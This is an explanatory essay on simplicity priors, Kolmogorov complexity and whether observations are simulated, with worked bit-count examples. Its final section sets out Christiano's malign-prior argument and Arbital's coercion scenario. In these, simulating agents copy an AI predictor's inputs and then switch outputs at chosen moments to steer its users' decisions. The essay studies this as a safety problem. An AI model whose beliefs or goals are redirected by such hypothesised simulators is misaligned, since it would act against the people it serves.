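# Simplicity priors and the probability of being simulated

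## How a simplicity prior turns observations into probabilities

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, giving more to those that a shorter computer program can express. The best known is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction. His presentation was not fully rigorous, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, credits Leonid Levin with making the framework precise a few years later. Advocates of the prior treat it as an ideal that describes how a reasoner with no background knowledge and unlimited computing power could learn from data.

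A predictor receives a stream of zeros and ones and has to state the probability that the next bit is a 1. The stream might come from a camera that films a street and sends its signal to a computer, but the predictor has no other access to the street or the camera. What probability should it assign to someone making the bits up?

The plain hypothesis is that the observed bits come from an ordinary sensor in an unsimulated world with the laws it appears to have. The simulation hypothesis is that something inside another world computes or chooses them. Both can account for every bit so far. If they do so equally well, the observations cannot distinguish between them, and their relative probability depends on how probable each was at the start. A simplicity prior sets those starting probabilities by comparing the lengths of programs.

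### Programs and description length

A program needs something to run on. A universal machine is a computer or programming language that can imitate every other one, given the right instructions, and the theory fixes one such machine and measures all program lengths on it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate the idea with two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of nines, and a very short program prints it. The other is random, and no program for it is much shorter than the digits themselves. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, captures the difference:

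K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x.

A stream of observations has no fixed end, so the theory uses a monotone machine, which reads its program and writes its output from left to right and never erases a bit it has written. Its programs may run forever, much as physical laws apply repeatedly to the present state of the world. A program fits the data if its output begins with the data, whatever it prints afterwards.

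### The universal prior

Suppose that someone feeds such a machine with coin tosses, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A given program of 20 bits turns up with probability 2⁻²⁰. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. It is a sum over programs:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

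"Minimal" means that the program would not produce x without its last bits. This condition keeps the sum from counting the same program many times with different junk bits added to the end.

Rathmanner and Hutter also derive the formula in a way that seems to assume no preference for simplicity. They treat all 2^L programs of some large length L as equally probable. If a program uses only its first ℓ bits, the remaining bits can be filled in 2^(L−ℓ) ways, so it accounts for 2^(L−ℓ) of the 2^L programs. Its share is therefore 2^(−ℓ), regardless of L, and each extra bit it needs halves its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations should be preferred.

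Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why these priors predict well. The same family of priors can also be represented using a biased source of bits instead of a fair coin, and the simple link between length and probability then disappears. The predictions are provably good because the prior gives every hypothesis in its class some positive weight, which is a weaker property than favoring short hypotheses. This objection is especially strong for the simulation question. When two hypotheses agree about all the data, the guarantee of good prediction doesn't determine their relative weights, so the comparison depends entirely on the length penalty, which the guarantee doesn't require.

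The probability that the next bit is 1, given data x, is M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added to the end. For example, if only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 10, 11 and 13 bits, their weights are in the proportion 8 to 4 to 1. If the 10-bit and 13-bit programs print a 1 next and the 11-bit program prints a 0, the probability of a 1 is 9/13, or about 69 percent. If the next bit is a 1, the 11-bit program is ruled out and the other two stay at 8 to 1. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Solomonoff rescaled them so that they add up to one.

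### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

The programs in that sum fix every bit, whereas many scientific hypotheses only give probabilities. A second formulation handles these directly. It takes every hypothesis ν whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, gives it the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and adds up:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), where ν(x) is the probability of x under hypothesis ν.

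Learning then follows Bayes' rule. After each bit, the user multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The two formulations agree up to a constant factor, even though one contains only deterministic programs and the other contains probabilistic hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter explain this with two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. A person who is 60 percent sure that the cat is behind the left door has a probabilistic opinion made up of two definite possibilities with weights attached.

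The agreement concerns predictions, and the weights on hypotheses are less firmly fixed. A discussion of *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* includes a small example. Suppose hypothesis A is an even blend of B and C. A prior that gives a third to each of the three makes the same forecasts as one that gives a half each to B and C and leaves A out. Assigning a probability to being simulated therefore requires some way of counting hypotheses. On a fixed machine, the sum over programs provides one, in which every program that describes a simulation contributes 2 to the power of minus its length. According to the same introduction, a hypothesis can get substantial weight from a great many long programs even if it has no short one.

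### Ten bits of difference

Suppose the shortest program for the plain hypothesis has n bits and the shortest program for some simulation hypothesis has n + 10. Because n cancels in the ratio, the plain hypothesis starts with odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, the simulation hypothesis would start with a probability of just under 0.1 percent.

An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. If both assigned the same probability, the odds do not change, so a billion bits of video that both predict equally well leave the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the plain hypothesis. Suppose the simulation hypothesis then assigns a probability of 0.8 to a later bit being 1, and the plain hypothesis assigns 0.4. If the bit is 1, the odds halve to 512 to 1, and ten such results in a row would make them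 even. If the bit is 0, the odds triple to 3,072 to 1, because the plain hypothesis assigned that result 0.6 and the simulation hypothesis 0.2. If a hypothesis assigned zero probability to the observed bit, its own probability falls to zero.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, points out that for any model, one can build another that behaves identically up to a chosen year and differently from then on. Until that year, both models make the same predictions, so the first model's past successes cannot eliminate the second, and only the second's greater length counts against it.

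The example compares two programs, but the prior sums over all of them. Suppose there are 1,024 simulation programs, each consistent with the data and 10 bits longer than the plain program. Together they have the same total weight as the plain program, so the odds are even. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the shortest program dominates the sum, so that M(x) is approximately 2^(−K(x)). This is compatible with the example because the extra programs only double the total, and approximations in this field routinely ignore constant factors. Here, however, that doubling raises the probability of being simulated from one in 1,025, with a single simulation program, to one half. Comparing only the shortest programs therefore gives a first estimate of the odds, which counting the longer ones could overturn.

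### The choice of machine, and what no machine can compute

Description lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but changing the machine shifts them by at most a constant number of bits. This is because any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter whose length does not depend on the data. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) translates this bound into probabilities, where changing the machine changes the prior by at most a constant factor.

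Researchers disagree about how reassuring this bound is. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, call it surprisingly strong. They compare it with the case of a fair coin and a very slightly biased one, whose probabilities for a long enough run of heads can differ by any factor, while two universal priors never differ by more than their fixed constant. Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. For two fixed machines, the difference per bit shrinks to zero as the data grow, but if the data are fixed first, the choice of machines can make the difference arbitrarily large. Any string, however complex, has a one-bit description on some universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) similarly notes that a poor enough machine weakens the guarantees on prediction error without limit.

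Rathmanner and Hutter reply that such machines are pathological and that one should instead use a "natural" machine, meaning one with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They concede that no agreed reference machine exists and that looking for the most natural one is circular. A 10-bit gap is small compared with an interpreter of even 100 bits, so a conclusion about whether we are simulated may depend on the choice of machine.

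No one can calculate the prior exactly either, because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually print the data. Running more programs for longer gives a total that never falls and approaches M(x) from below, but there is no way to know how far it still has to rise. The forecast for the next bit is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such quantities. Sterkenburg notes that approximations to it converge in the limit but need not improve at every step. The difficulty is general, since no computable method of prediction can learn every computable sequence, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

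The universal prior is uncomputable, but it learns to predict data from any computable source, with a total expected error limited by the source's description length. It can predict the bits well and still give a false account of where they come from.

### Pointers

A program that computes a whole world can predict what a camera in that world records only if it also specifies where in that world to look. The part of the program that specifies this is called the pointer.

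Hutter uses separate programs for the universe and the observer. The first, q, computes the history of a universe. The second, s, takes that history as input and extracts what a particular observer records. Hutter uses a video camera as a stand-in for the observer. Among the pairs of programs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter's rule selects the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s).

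Without the second term, the rule would give high probability to absurd theories. For example, a tiny program can write the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) as one endless string. Every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. As a theory, this program is short but useless, because finding our universe in the string takes an address about as long as the record itself. The second term adds the length of that address, which turns the theory from one of the shortest into one of the longest.

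In an ordinary universe the pointer is far cheaper. Hutter's rough figures assume that one can list the stars in order of their creation:

| What the pointer picks out | Number of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun among all stars so far | about 3 × 10²² | 75 |
| The Earth among the planets | 8 | 3 |
| One person among all living people | 7 billion | 33 |

The total is 111 bits. Hutter considers such additions to a theory's length tiny next to the predictive gains of modern cosmology, which explains why a good theory can put its observers at an unremarkable spot in a huge universe and still be favored. But 111 bits correspond to a factor of about 2.6 × 10³³ in the odds, so a rival hypothesis that could omit even part of the pointer would gain a large advantage.

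The figures also don't cover extracting the data. After the program finds a person or a camera, it must follow that target as it moves. McQueen and Müller describe a mechanism that tracks someone's brain through the galaxy for several years. The program must also specify which signals count as the input and how to convert them into zeros and ones. Similarly, the program for a simulation hypothesis computes some other world and must specify which events in that world supply the bits.

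### Three claims that often run together

"Being in a simulation" can mean that something inside another world computes ours, whether or not anyone intended it. A grid of cells with very simple rules, run for long enough, might come to contain a process that computes our physics. If that process is exact, the simulation hypothesis makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that our world is not simulated, so no observation can change the odds between them.

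This claim is easy to confuse with the prior's use of programs to represent every hypothesis, including the plain one. McQueen and Müller debate a theory built on the universal prior. In setting it out, they stress that the prior's machines are mathematical ingredients and that its definition does not imply that any actual computation takes place. A program counts as a simulation hypothesis if the world it computes contains a further computer or agent that the bits come from.

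People may instead mean that agents with aims choose the inputs. These agents could compose a stream of bits without computing a world that contains a street or a camera. They also would not have to deceive anyone about the future. If they aimed to keep an accurate replica running, they would choose exactly the bits that the apparent laws imply, and the forecasts would again match those of the plain hypothesis.

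Whether the inputs will depart from the apparent laws at some moment is a separate question. A departure requires neither agents nor another world, since a program can follow the laws of physics up to a certain step and print only zeros after it. Hutter's rival model, whose behaviour changes in a chosen year, is an example. Such a program must contain instructions for when to change and what to print afterwards, and these extra bits reduce its weight from the beginning. Where agents have crafted what comes next, the moment of change is called the switch. Until the switch, this hypothesis predicts as well as the hypothesis that the laws continue to hold, so the observations do not reduce its relative weight.

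The hypothesis that another world computes this one changes a forecast only if it predicts different observations from the plain hypothesis. A predictor could assign 90 percent probability to another world computing this one, faithfully and forever, and still make the same forecast of tomorrow's bits as if the plain hypothesis were certain. If it assigns 1 percent to the simulation departing tomorrow from what the plain hypothesis predicts, its forecast of tomorrow's bits can change by up to one percentage point.

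## What a simulation hypothesis costs in bits

A simulated street seems to need everything a real street needs, plus a computer to run it and someone to build the computer. On this view, the simulation hypothesis must have a longer program than the plain hypothesis, so a simplicity prior must give it less weight.

Philosophers have made a similar argument against skepticism about the external world. Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, argued that the ordinary view of the world explains our experiences better than skeptical rivals such as a deceiving demon. Matthew Gifford replied in *Skepticism and elegance* (2013) that this strategy fails because it ignores the gap between an object having certain properties and appearing to have them.

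Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, defends a geometric version of Vogel's strategy. When someone looks at the corner of a room and steps sideways, the three lines that meet there change length and angle but stay joined, as they would if the corner were solid. Stable three-dimensional objects explain countless such changes at once. This is a good reason to prefer a program that computes solid objects to one that lists images, but it does not count against a computer simulation of the room, which also computes solid objects.

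Hasan claims only that the ordinary hypothesis beats each traditional skeptical hypothesis. It could still be less probable than all of them together. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, examines this possibility by counting layers of simulation. A world in which nobody builds a realistic simulation has complexity level 1. If someone builds one, the world has level 2, and if the simulated people build their own, it has level 3. There is no highest level, but the probabilities of all the levels must add up to one. Bradley argues that the only non-arbitrary way to do this is to make each level less probable than the one before.

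Level 1 is then more probable than any other single level. Bradley nevertheless considers the support for an unsimulated world small, since the levels with simulations can together outweigh level 1. Their combined share depends on how fast the probability falls from one level to the next. If each level is 10 percent less probable than the one before, level 1 gets 10 percent and the others share 90 percent. If each further level adds 10 bits, level 1 gets 99.9 percent. The strength of the argument from extra machinery therefore depends on how many bits the machinery adds.

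### Why the machinery may add nothing

A program that computes a world needs only rules and a starting state. Everything that happens later follows from them, so the program does not have to list the world's contents. A world can therefore be simpler than some of its parts. For example, a short program can print every binary number in order, but printing only one long number from that string usually takes a longer program.

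John Conway's Game of Life shows how short a world's rules can be. It is a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the game to argue that a lawful universe can take very few bits to specify and still produce very rich outcomes. The essay adds that agents with preferences are quite likely to evolve somewhere in such a universe. If they do, and then build computers, the program that computes their world still contains no instructions about agents or computers.

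Paul Christiano's argument that simulators could dominate the universal prior fails if the simulators do not evolve by themselves. Wyeth (2025) points out in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that a program with a built-in specification of intelligence could more simply compute our own world and use the specification to find an observer there, without any simulators.

Wyeth also credits Abram Demski with noticing that the agents probably have to evolve fairly early. The universal prior does not give a program less weight for running a long time, but specifying a late moment in the run can take many bits. Naming one step among the first 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits, unless that step has a shorter description.

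### The two sums

The natural program for each hypothesis has three parts:

Plain hypothesis: K(laws) + K(starting conditions | laws) + pointer to the sensor

Simulation hypothesis: K(outer laws) + K(outer starting conditions | outer laws) + pointer to the simulated stream

The vertical bar means "given", so K(starting conditions | laws) is the number of bits needed to describe the starting conditions to a machine that already has the laws. The "outer" world is the one that contains the simulators.

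The second sum leaves out the bits needed to describe the laws of our own world, but the pointer can add many of them back. Simulators who run many worlds produce many streams, and the program must single out the one that matches our observations. If the simulators work through all possible worlds in order of program length, singling out ours takes about as many bits as describing its laws and starting conditions directly. For a related reason, Wyeth lists the simplicity of our world among the argument's requirements, since the simulators would otherwise have to run far more simulations before they reached ours.

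Wei Dai, whose comment Wyeth quotes at length, removes the laws from the comparison by assumption. In Dai's version both worlds are deterministic, neither branches, and they share the same laws of physics P. Only their starting conditions differ. A civilization in the outer world has colonized its universe and maintains a trillion full-scale physical reconstructions of our planet, each with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. Dai compares the following lengths:

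The real planet: K(P) + K(ICs_P | P) + K(Ptr_P | ...)

One reconstruction: K(P) + K(ICs_A | P) + K(Ptr_Sim | ...)

"ICs" stands for initial conditions, "Ptr" stands for the pointer, and the dots stand for everything the program has already specified. K(P) occurs in both lines and cancels. The nanobots and the building work add no bits, because they follow from running P on the outer world's initial conditions. Dai concludes that each reconstruction has roughly the same weight as the real planet.

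This requires that civilizations like ours become simulators reasonably often. If only one in a thousand did, the simulation hypothesis would lose about 10 bits. Dai expects each such civilization to run enough simulations to more than make up for such losses.

A reader's comment under Wyeth's post suggests that simulators might arise later in our own universe and replay the records of what a predictor once observed. The two hypotheses would then share both their laws and their starting conditions. They would differ only in their pointers, one leading to the original sensor and the other to the replay.

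### A worked example

The table below gives invented figures, in bits, for the more general case in which the outer world has its own laws. It splits the pointer to the simulated stream into three parts and covers two kinds of simulators.

| What the program specifies | Plain hypothesis | Simulators who copy everything | Simulators who copy only decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outer world's laws and starting conditions | 0 | 250 | 250 |
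| Where the simulators store their streams | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Our world, with its laws and starting conditions | 1,100 | 1,100 | 900 |
| The sensor within our world | 300 | 300 | 40 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,800 | 1,340 |

If the simulators copy every possible world and record every place in each one, their choices don't narrow down which world and sensor are ours, so the program must specify both. That takes the same 1,400 bits as the plain hypothesis, plus 400 bits for the outer world and the location of the streams. In this case the extra machinery does make the simulation hypothesis less probable, with odds of 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of the plain hypothesis.

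Suppose that the simulators copy only the inputs of decision-makers. They skip all the worlds without life, so in this example singling out our world takes 900 bits instead of 1,100. They also skip the rocks and empty space within our world, so specifying the sensor takes 40 bits instead of 300. Together, these changes remove 460 bits, more than the 400 that the outer world adds. The simulation hypothesis is then 60 bits shorter than the alternative, which favors it by about 10¹⁸ to 1.

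The sensor is the item that changes most between the two cases. Wyeth reaches a similar result and reduces the question to whether the outer world's laws take more bits than a pointer to our planet. Wyeth uses an example from Vanessa Kosoy to explain why that pointer requires any bits. Under the universal prior, a stream of observations might come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust. The plain program has to specify that the stream comes from an instrument or a brain, whereas simulators interested only in decision-makers have already excluded the stars and the dust.

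Wyeth also gives a reason to expect any lead for the simulation hypothesis to be small. Intelligent life pervades the outer world, so that world's laws give a fairly short description of intelligence, which would also help a plain program find our planet. In the example, a plain program could compute the outer world just to look up which world and which sensor the simulators selected, then compute our world directly and read the sensor there. If the additional instructions took 10 bits, this program would be 1,350 bits long. The simulation hypothesis would still be ahead, but by 1,024 to 1 instead of 10¹⁸ to 1.

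These totals cover only the observations so far and leave out the bits that specify when the switch comes. Wyeth treats the possible moments as a single hypothesis with an unknown date. Under this hypothesis, the simulators may intervene after any "pivotal moment" that has a short description. Fewer than 2²⁰ (about a million) moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so such moments become rare as time passes. A predictor that passes them without an intervention should eventually conclude that it is not in a simulation of this type. Wyeth says this could take many years, because the description length of a date grows very slowly.

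### Whether more copies carry more weight

A civilization with the resources of a whole universe might produce the same stream a trillion times. Each copy that a program can locate adds to the universal prior's sum, by an amount that depends on the program's length.

Suppose first that a program describes the copies as a numbered list, using b bits for the outer world and the list, and then gives the number of one copy. A number between 1 and N takes log₂ N bits. Each copy therefore has a program of b + log₂ N bits, and the N programs together have the weight

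N × 2^(−b − log₂ N) = 2^(−b).

The total weight doesn't depend on N, the number of copies. With 2⁴⁰ copies, about 1.1 trillion, there are 2⁴⁰ times as many programs as with one copy, but each is 40 bits longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Other ways of numbering the copies, such as giving short codes to a few and long codes to the rest, don't increase the total. No code may be the beginning of another, because the machine has to detect where each one ends, and the weights of such codes never add up to more than one.

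The pointer could instead name a position, meaning a place and time in the outer world, and the program could print whatever stream it finds there. Suppose that there are 2²⁰⁰ positions, so that naming one takes 200 bits, and that the outer world and the instructions for reading a position take a bits. A single copy then has the weight 2^(−a − 200). If 2⁴⁰ positions hold copies, 2⁴⁰ different programs print the stream, and their total weight is

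2⁴⁰ × 2^(−a − 200) = 2^(−a − 160).

This time the copies raise the weight by the full factor of 2⁴⁰. The total is 2^(−a) times the share of positions that hold copies, which is 2⁻¹⁶⁰ here. A share cannot exceed one, so the total cannot exceed 2^(−a), however many copies there are. Simulators who filled their entire universe with copies would gain 160 bits over those with 2⁴⁰ copies.

The prior adds up programs of both types, so how much the number of copies matters depends on which type contributes more. If describing the list takes 150 bits more than a, the list contributes 2^(−a − 150). That is 1,024 times the contribution from the positions of 2⁴⁰ copies, so going from one copy to 2⁴⁰ raises the total by less than 0.1 percent. The positions would contribute as much as the list only at 2⁵⁰ copies, or about 10¹⁵. If describing the list takes 190 bits more than a, the same increase in copies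 multiplies the total by about a billion.

Dai and Wyeth disagree about this factor. Dai says a trillion reconstructions, each with about the weight of the real planet, would overwhelm it, so its inhabitants should constantly predict departures from their ordinary physics. In the comments under the post, Wyeth denies that a civilization with a trillion simulations gets "a factor of a trillion" over what a single simulation would give it. Dai's claim fits pointers that specify positions, while Wyeth's fits pointers that use a list. With 2⁴⁰ copies among 2²⁰⁰ positions, the full factor appears only if describing the list takes well over 200 bits, and it disappears if the description takes well under 160 bits.

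Dai's comparison also assumes that the real planet has no description shorter than its position. Hutter singles out a person in 111 bits by going through the stars and planets. If that figure held here, and if the two worlds' laws and starting conditions took the same number of bits to specify, the real planet would outweigh 2⁴⁰ copies found by position, which together have the weight of a single 160-bit description. A short description that applied equally well to the reconstructions would help them in the same way, so the result depends on whether something simple, perhaps its early date, distinguishes the original from its copies.

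Dai also considers what happens to the copies over time. A simulation in which the nanobots intervene stops matching the data once the real planet has passed that moment undisturbed. The simulators could then end it and use its resources for a new copy that begins from an untouched record. Neither the share of positions with matching copies nor the weight of the simulations relative to the real planet would have to fall.

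### Counting observers instead of bits

Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument reaches a high probability of being simulated without using programs. In Bradley's reconstruction, the reasoner lives in a world with many simulated agents, anyone in such a world is probably a simulated agent, and so the reasoner is probably one too.

The second step is to count observers and weight them equally. If there are a trillion simulated observers and one unsimulated one, and none of them can tell which kind they are, the probability of being the unsimulated one is about one in a trillion. Doubling the number of simulations would halve that probability. Under the universal prior, doubling the number might not change it, and two observers with identical experiences can have very different weights if one can be located with a shorter description.

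The arguments are also about different worlds. Bostrom's first premise concerns the reasoner's own world, and it is false if nobody there ever builds such simulations. The universal prior gives weight to every outer world that a program can compute, including worlds whose laws have nothing in common with ours.

Bradley uses the layers to reduce the probability of Bostrom's first premise. A world with simulations has at least one more layer than a world without them, so its prior probability is lower. Further simulations on the same layer add no complexity, as in Dai's version, where a trillion reconstructions follow from the same laws and starting conditions as one. Suppose the extra layer adds 10 bits of complexity. The first premise then has a probability of just under 0.1 percent, and the probability of being simulated stays below that however many simulations the world contains, because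 observers are counted only within that world. Anyone who gives more credence to worlds merely because they contain more observers would reject this limit.

### UDASSA

UDASSA tries to use the universal prior to answer Bostrom's question of which observer one is likely to be. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for the universal prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption". UDASSA gives each observer a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the program that computes a world and picks out that observer's experiences. Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it in two 2021 essays, the first about the universal prior in general and the second about its use for questions about which observer one is.

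Carlsmith tests the approach on simple cases. Suppose a coin toss decides how many identical men wake up. If it lands heads, one man wakes in room 0. If it lands tails, two men wake, in rooms 0 and 1. Suppose also that the two worlds take the same number of bits to specify, and that the pointer is a fixed instruction followed by the room number in binary. All three possible men then have programs of the same length, so each gets a third of the probability, and the chance of heads is one third. Assigning equal probability to every possible observer would give the same answer.

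With a million rooms, the two methods give different results. The number 1 takes one binary digit and the number 10 takes four (1010), so the man in room 1 gets eight times the weight of the man in room 10. On Carlsmith's machine, which uses three symbols instead of two, the factor is 27. The men have the same experiences, live in the same world, and differ only in their room numbers.

Unequal weights let UDASSA handle infinite worlds in which a plain count of observers fails. Infinitely many observers can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one, but weights that shrink fast enough have a finite total.

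Carlsmith thinks the drawbacks are too great in finite cases and illustrates them with a bet. A person wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other occasion. Carlsmith's machine gives room 1 a probability of 75 percent. Each time, someone offers the person a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so the person accepts both times and loses $40 overall. Carlsmith does not believe that someone who walked out of the room would find the number 1 on the door three times out of four.

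He also doubts that the shortest program divides neatly into a world and a pointer. A program might be shorter if it specified both at once, for instance if the bits that encode the laws also served as the coordinates of a place. The calculations for the plain hypothesis and the simulation hypothesis both assume this division, so they give the lengths of the most obvious programs, and shorter ones may exist for either hypothesis.

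Even if the division holds, no one knows what the shortest pointer is, and door numbers are only a stand-in for it. A pointer that selects at random from all the members of some class of observers would put the chance of heads in the coin case at one half instead of one third. Carlsmith adds that any pointer to observers should be long, since "observer" is a complicated notion, and that a pointer in the language of physics would more naturally pick out something like a quark. This is close to Wyeth's point about stars and dust clouds, which Wyeth takes as a possible advantage for simulators. Carlsmith tentatively takes it as a reason to doubt UDASSA, because UDASSA seems to have predicted that we would not be observers at all.

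In the first essay, Carlsmith raises a further doubt that would remain even if someone found the shortest program. Suppose that on the chosen machine this program runs the Game of Life until a simulation of our physics appears, then prints what we see. Its predictions would be perfect even if our world were unsimulated. To conclude that we live inside the Game of Life, we would have to trust the machine's ranking of programs as a guide to what exists, and Carlsmith finds no argument for this that satisfies him.

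Carlsmith's discussion of thick wires bears most directly on the dispute about a trillion simulations. Christiano considered a computer two atoms thick that splits into two computers, each one atom thick. He argued that the split leaves the total weight of the simulated experience unchanged, because one pointer leads to each layer both before and after the split. A simulation on the thicker computer therefore has twice the weight of one on a thin computer. Carlsmith objects that this assumes pointers name arrangements of atoms. If they named computers or causal structures instead, thickness would make no difference. He knows of no way to tell which kind of pointer is shortest, and the weight of Dai's trillion reconstructions also depends on the answer.

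## How agents inside simple programs could come to steer the universal prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that agents living inside very short programs could control most of the universal prior's weight whenever someone used it for an important decision. He calls these agents consequentialists, meaning that they have preferences and act on them. They are the simulators whose programs compete with the plain hypothesis, and he offers a reason why they would copy someone else's inputs. Researchers call a prior malign if much of its weight lies on hypotheses in which agents choose the predictions to serve their own aims.

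### From a short program to a switch

Christiano imagines an AI that uses the universal prior to predict the signal from a camera in 2020, and people who make economically significant decisions based on the predictions. A straightforward program for the signal has to compute our universe and point to the camera within it. Christiano thinks this program would be much shorter than existing compression software, but still long enough that a shorter one might exist.

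The rival program computes a different world with simple laws. Christiano expects that a Turing machine, a basic model of a computer that follows a small table of rules, needs only two to four internal states to run a physics rich enough for life. If the program runs long enough, life evolves and spreads until it controls most of that world.

The inhabitants study their physics and find that it has a very short description in some programming language. They can infer that their world has noticeable weight in any universal prior that measures length in that language, and that their actions affect what the program prints.

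Next, the agents have to guess where the program's output channel is, meaning which events in their world it prints. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 on, prints a 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Humans could determine what this program predicts by moving iron. But because the program is long, it has very little weight in the prior, so agents who wanted influence would look for simpler channels. Critics deny that the agents could find and control such a channel, which the argument requires.

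The inhabitants must also decide what to send. They simulate other worlds and search them for users of the prior or, as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) specifies, of a similar procedure that a computer could carry out. They select users whose prior favors the inhabitants' own world and whose decisions affect something the inhabitants care about. Then they reproduce the data that one of these users sees, such as the camera's signal, in the output channel. Each correct bit eliminates programs that predicted something else, so the inhabitants' program gains a larger share of the remaining weight.

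At a moment they choose, the simulators change their output so that it no longer matches what the camera will record. This changes the user's forecast and perhaps the user's decision. Xu's example of a decision they might want to influence is which program to write and run next, because the simulators could use it to get the user to write a program that creates them in the user's world. Christiano expects some civilizations to predict accurately forever, but he thinks most would have an agenda and would eventually give up some of their weight to pursue it.

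Suppose that simulators hold 99.9 percent of the weight, and that nine tenths of them switch at the same decision, sending a 0 where the camera will record a 1. The user then gives the 0 a probability of about 90 percent. When the 1 arrives, the programs that switched drop out, and the odds in favor of simulators fall from 999:1 to about 100:1. Two more such switches would make the odds about even.

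### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2014, Nick Bostrom described a related effect, which he called "anthropic capture". He presented it as a way to control an AI that suspects it is in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, last updated March 2016) treats the effect as a security problem. In its scenario, a distant superintelligence simulates many copies of an AI, so the original can't tell whether it is one of the copies. Suppose the AI's goals refer to whatever causes its inputs, such as the programmers at its keyboard. If the AI concludes that the superintelligence is probably the cause, the superintelligence can influence what it does.

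According to the article, this requires the AI to reason about the causes of its inputs and to have goals that its beliefs about those causes can redirect. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to care about its part of the universe and to follow a logical decision theory. An agent following such a theory treats its choice as also determining what others conclude when they reason accurately about it. Arbital credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version. In a comment on the article, Christiano declined to have the problem named after him because he thought several people had understood it before he wrote about it.

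This version depends on the number of copies, whereas Christiano's 2016 argument depends on program length. In the same comments, he says that giving every observer the same probability is a critical failure of learning. He adds that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent built on the universal prior, does not do this. It weighs every predictor against the others, including fairly simple ones that reject the simulation argument.

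Both versions need an explanation of how agents could influence a world in which nobody runs their program. Christiano answers that a user can reason about the universal prior without running the programs in it. To estimate the prior's forecast, the user must work out what the simulators would do, so their policy affects the estimate. An agent who considers only what its actions cause would see no reason to adopt such a policy. Christiano expects many people to disagree with him mainly on this point, and he concedes that the argument fails if no agents reason in the required way.

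He considers another version more robust, in which a user simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to manipulating the prior. The civilizations' commitments would then influence the user's beliefs through ordinary causation.

### The anthropic update

Simulators gain probability relative to the plain hypothesis by selecting whose data they copy. Christiano calls this gain the anthropic update. Part of it comes from choosing important decisions, and part from choosing users with the right universal machine.

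In one of Christiano's examples, only one stream of data in a quadrillion is worth influencing. Simulators who pick at random among the streams worth influencing save about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion, compared with a program that must pick one from all the streams. The plain hypothesis does not save these bits because, as Wyeth notes, the universal prior does not assume that an agent or a computer is doing the predicting.

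The saving from the choice of machine is less obvious. Christiano imagines a civilization that discovers that a 22-state Turing machine describes its entire physics. The civilization sees nothing especially deep in Turing machines, but from simulating other histories it knows that perhaps one civilization in a million uses them to define a universal prior. Those civilizations give its world a high weight and all others give it a low one, so it can ignore the others, which saves another 20 bits.

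The following sums compare two ways of reaching a user in our world whose prior uses machine U. All lengths are measured on U.

Without simulators: our world + an important prediction in it + made with a prior based on U + which such user

With simulators: the simulators and their channel + our world + which such user

The simulators' program leaves out the two middle terms of the first sum because the simulators' search has already applied both conditions. If those terms total 70 bits and specifying the simulators and their channel takes 60, the simulators' program is 10 bits shorter.

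Someone objected that the saving from the choice of machine would cancel out. Agents whose world is simple on U would mostly want to influence other worlds that are simple on U, and would neglect ours if it is simple only on some other machine. Christiano answered that the program without simulators also has to describe our world on U, so the length of that description appears in both sums and does not reduce the saving. The objector accepted this answer.

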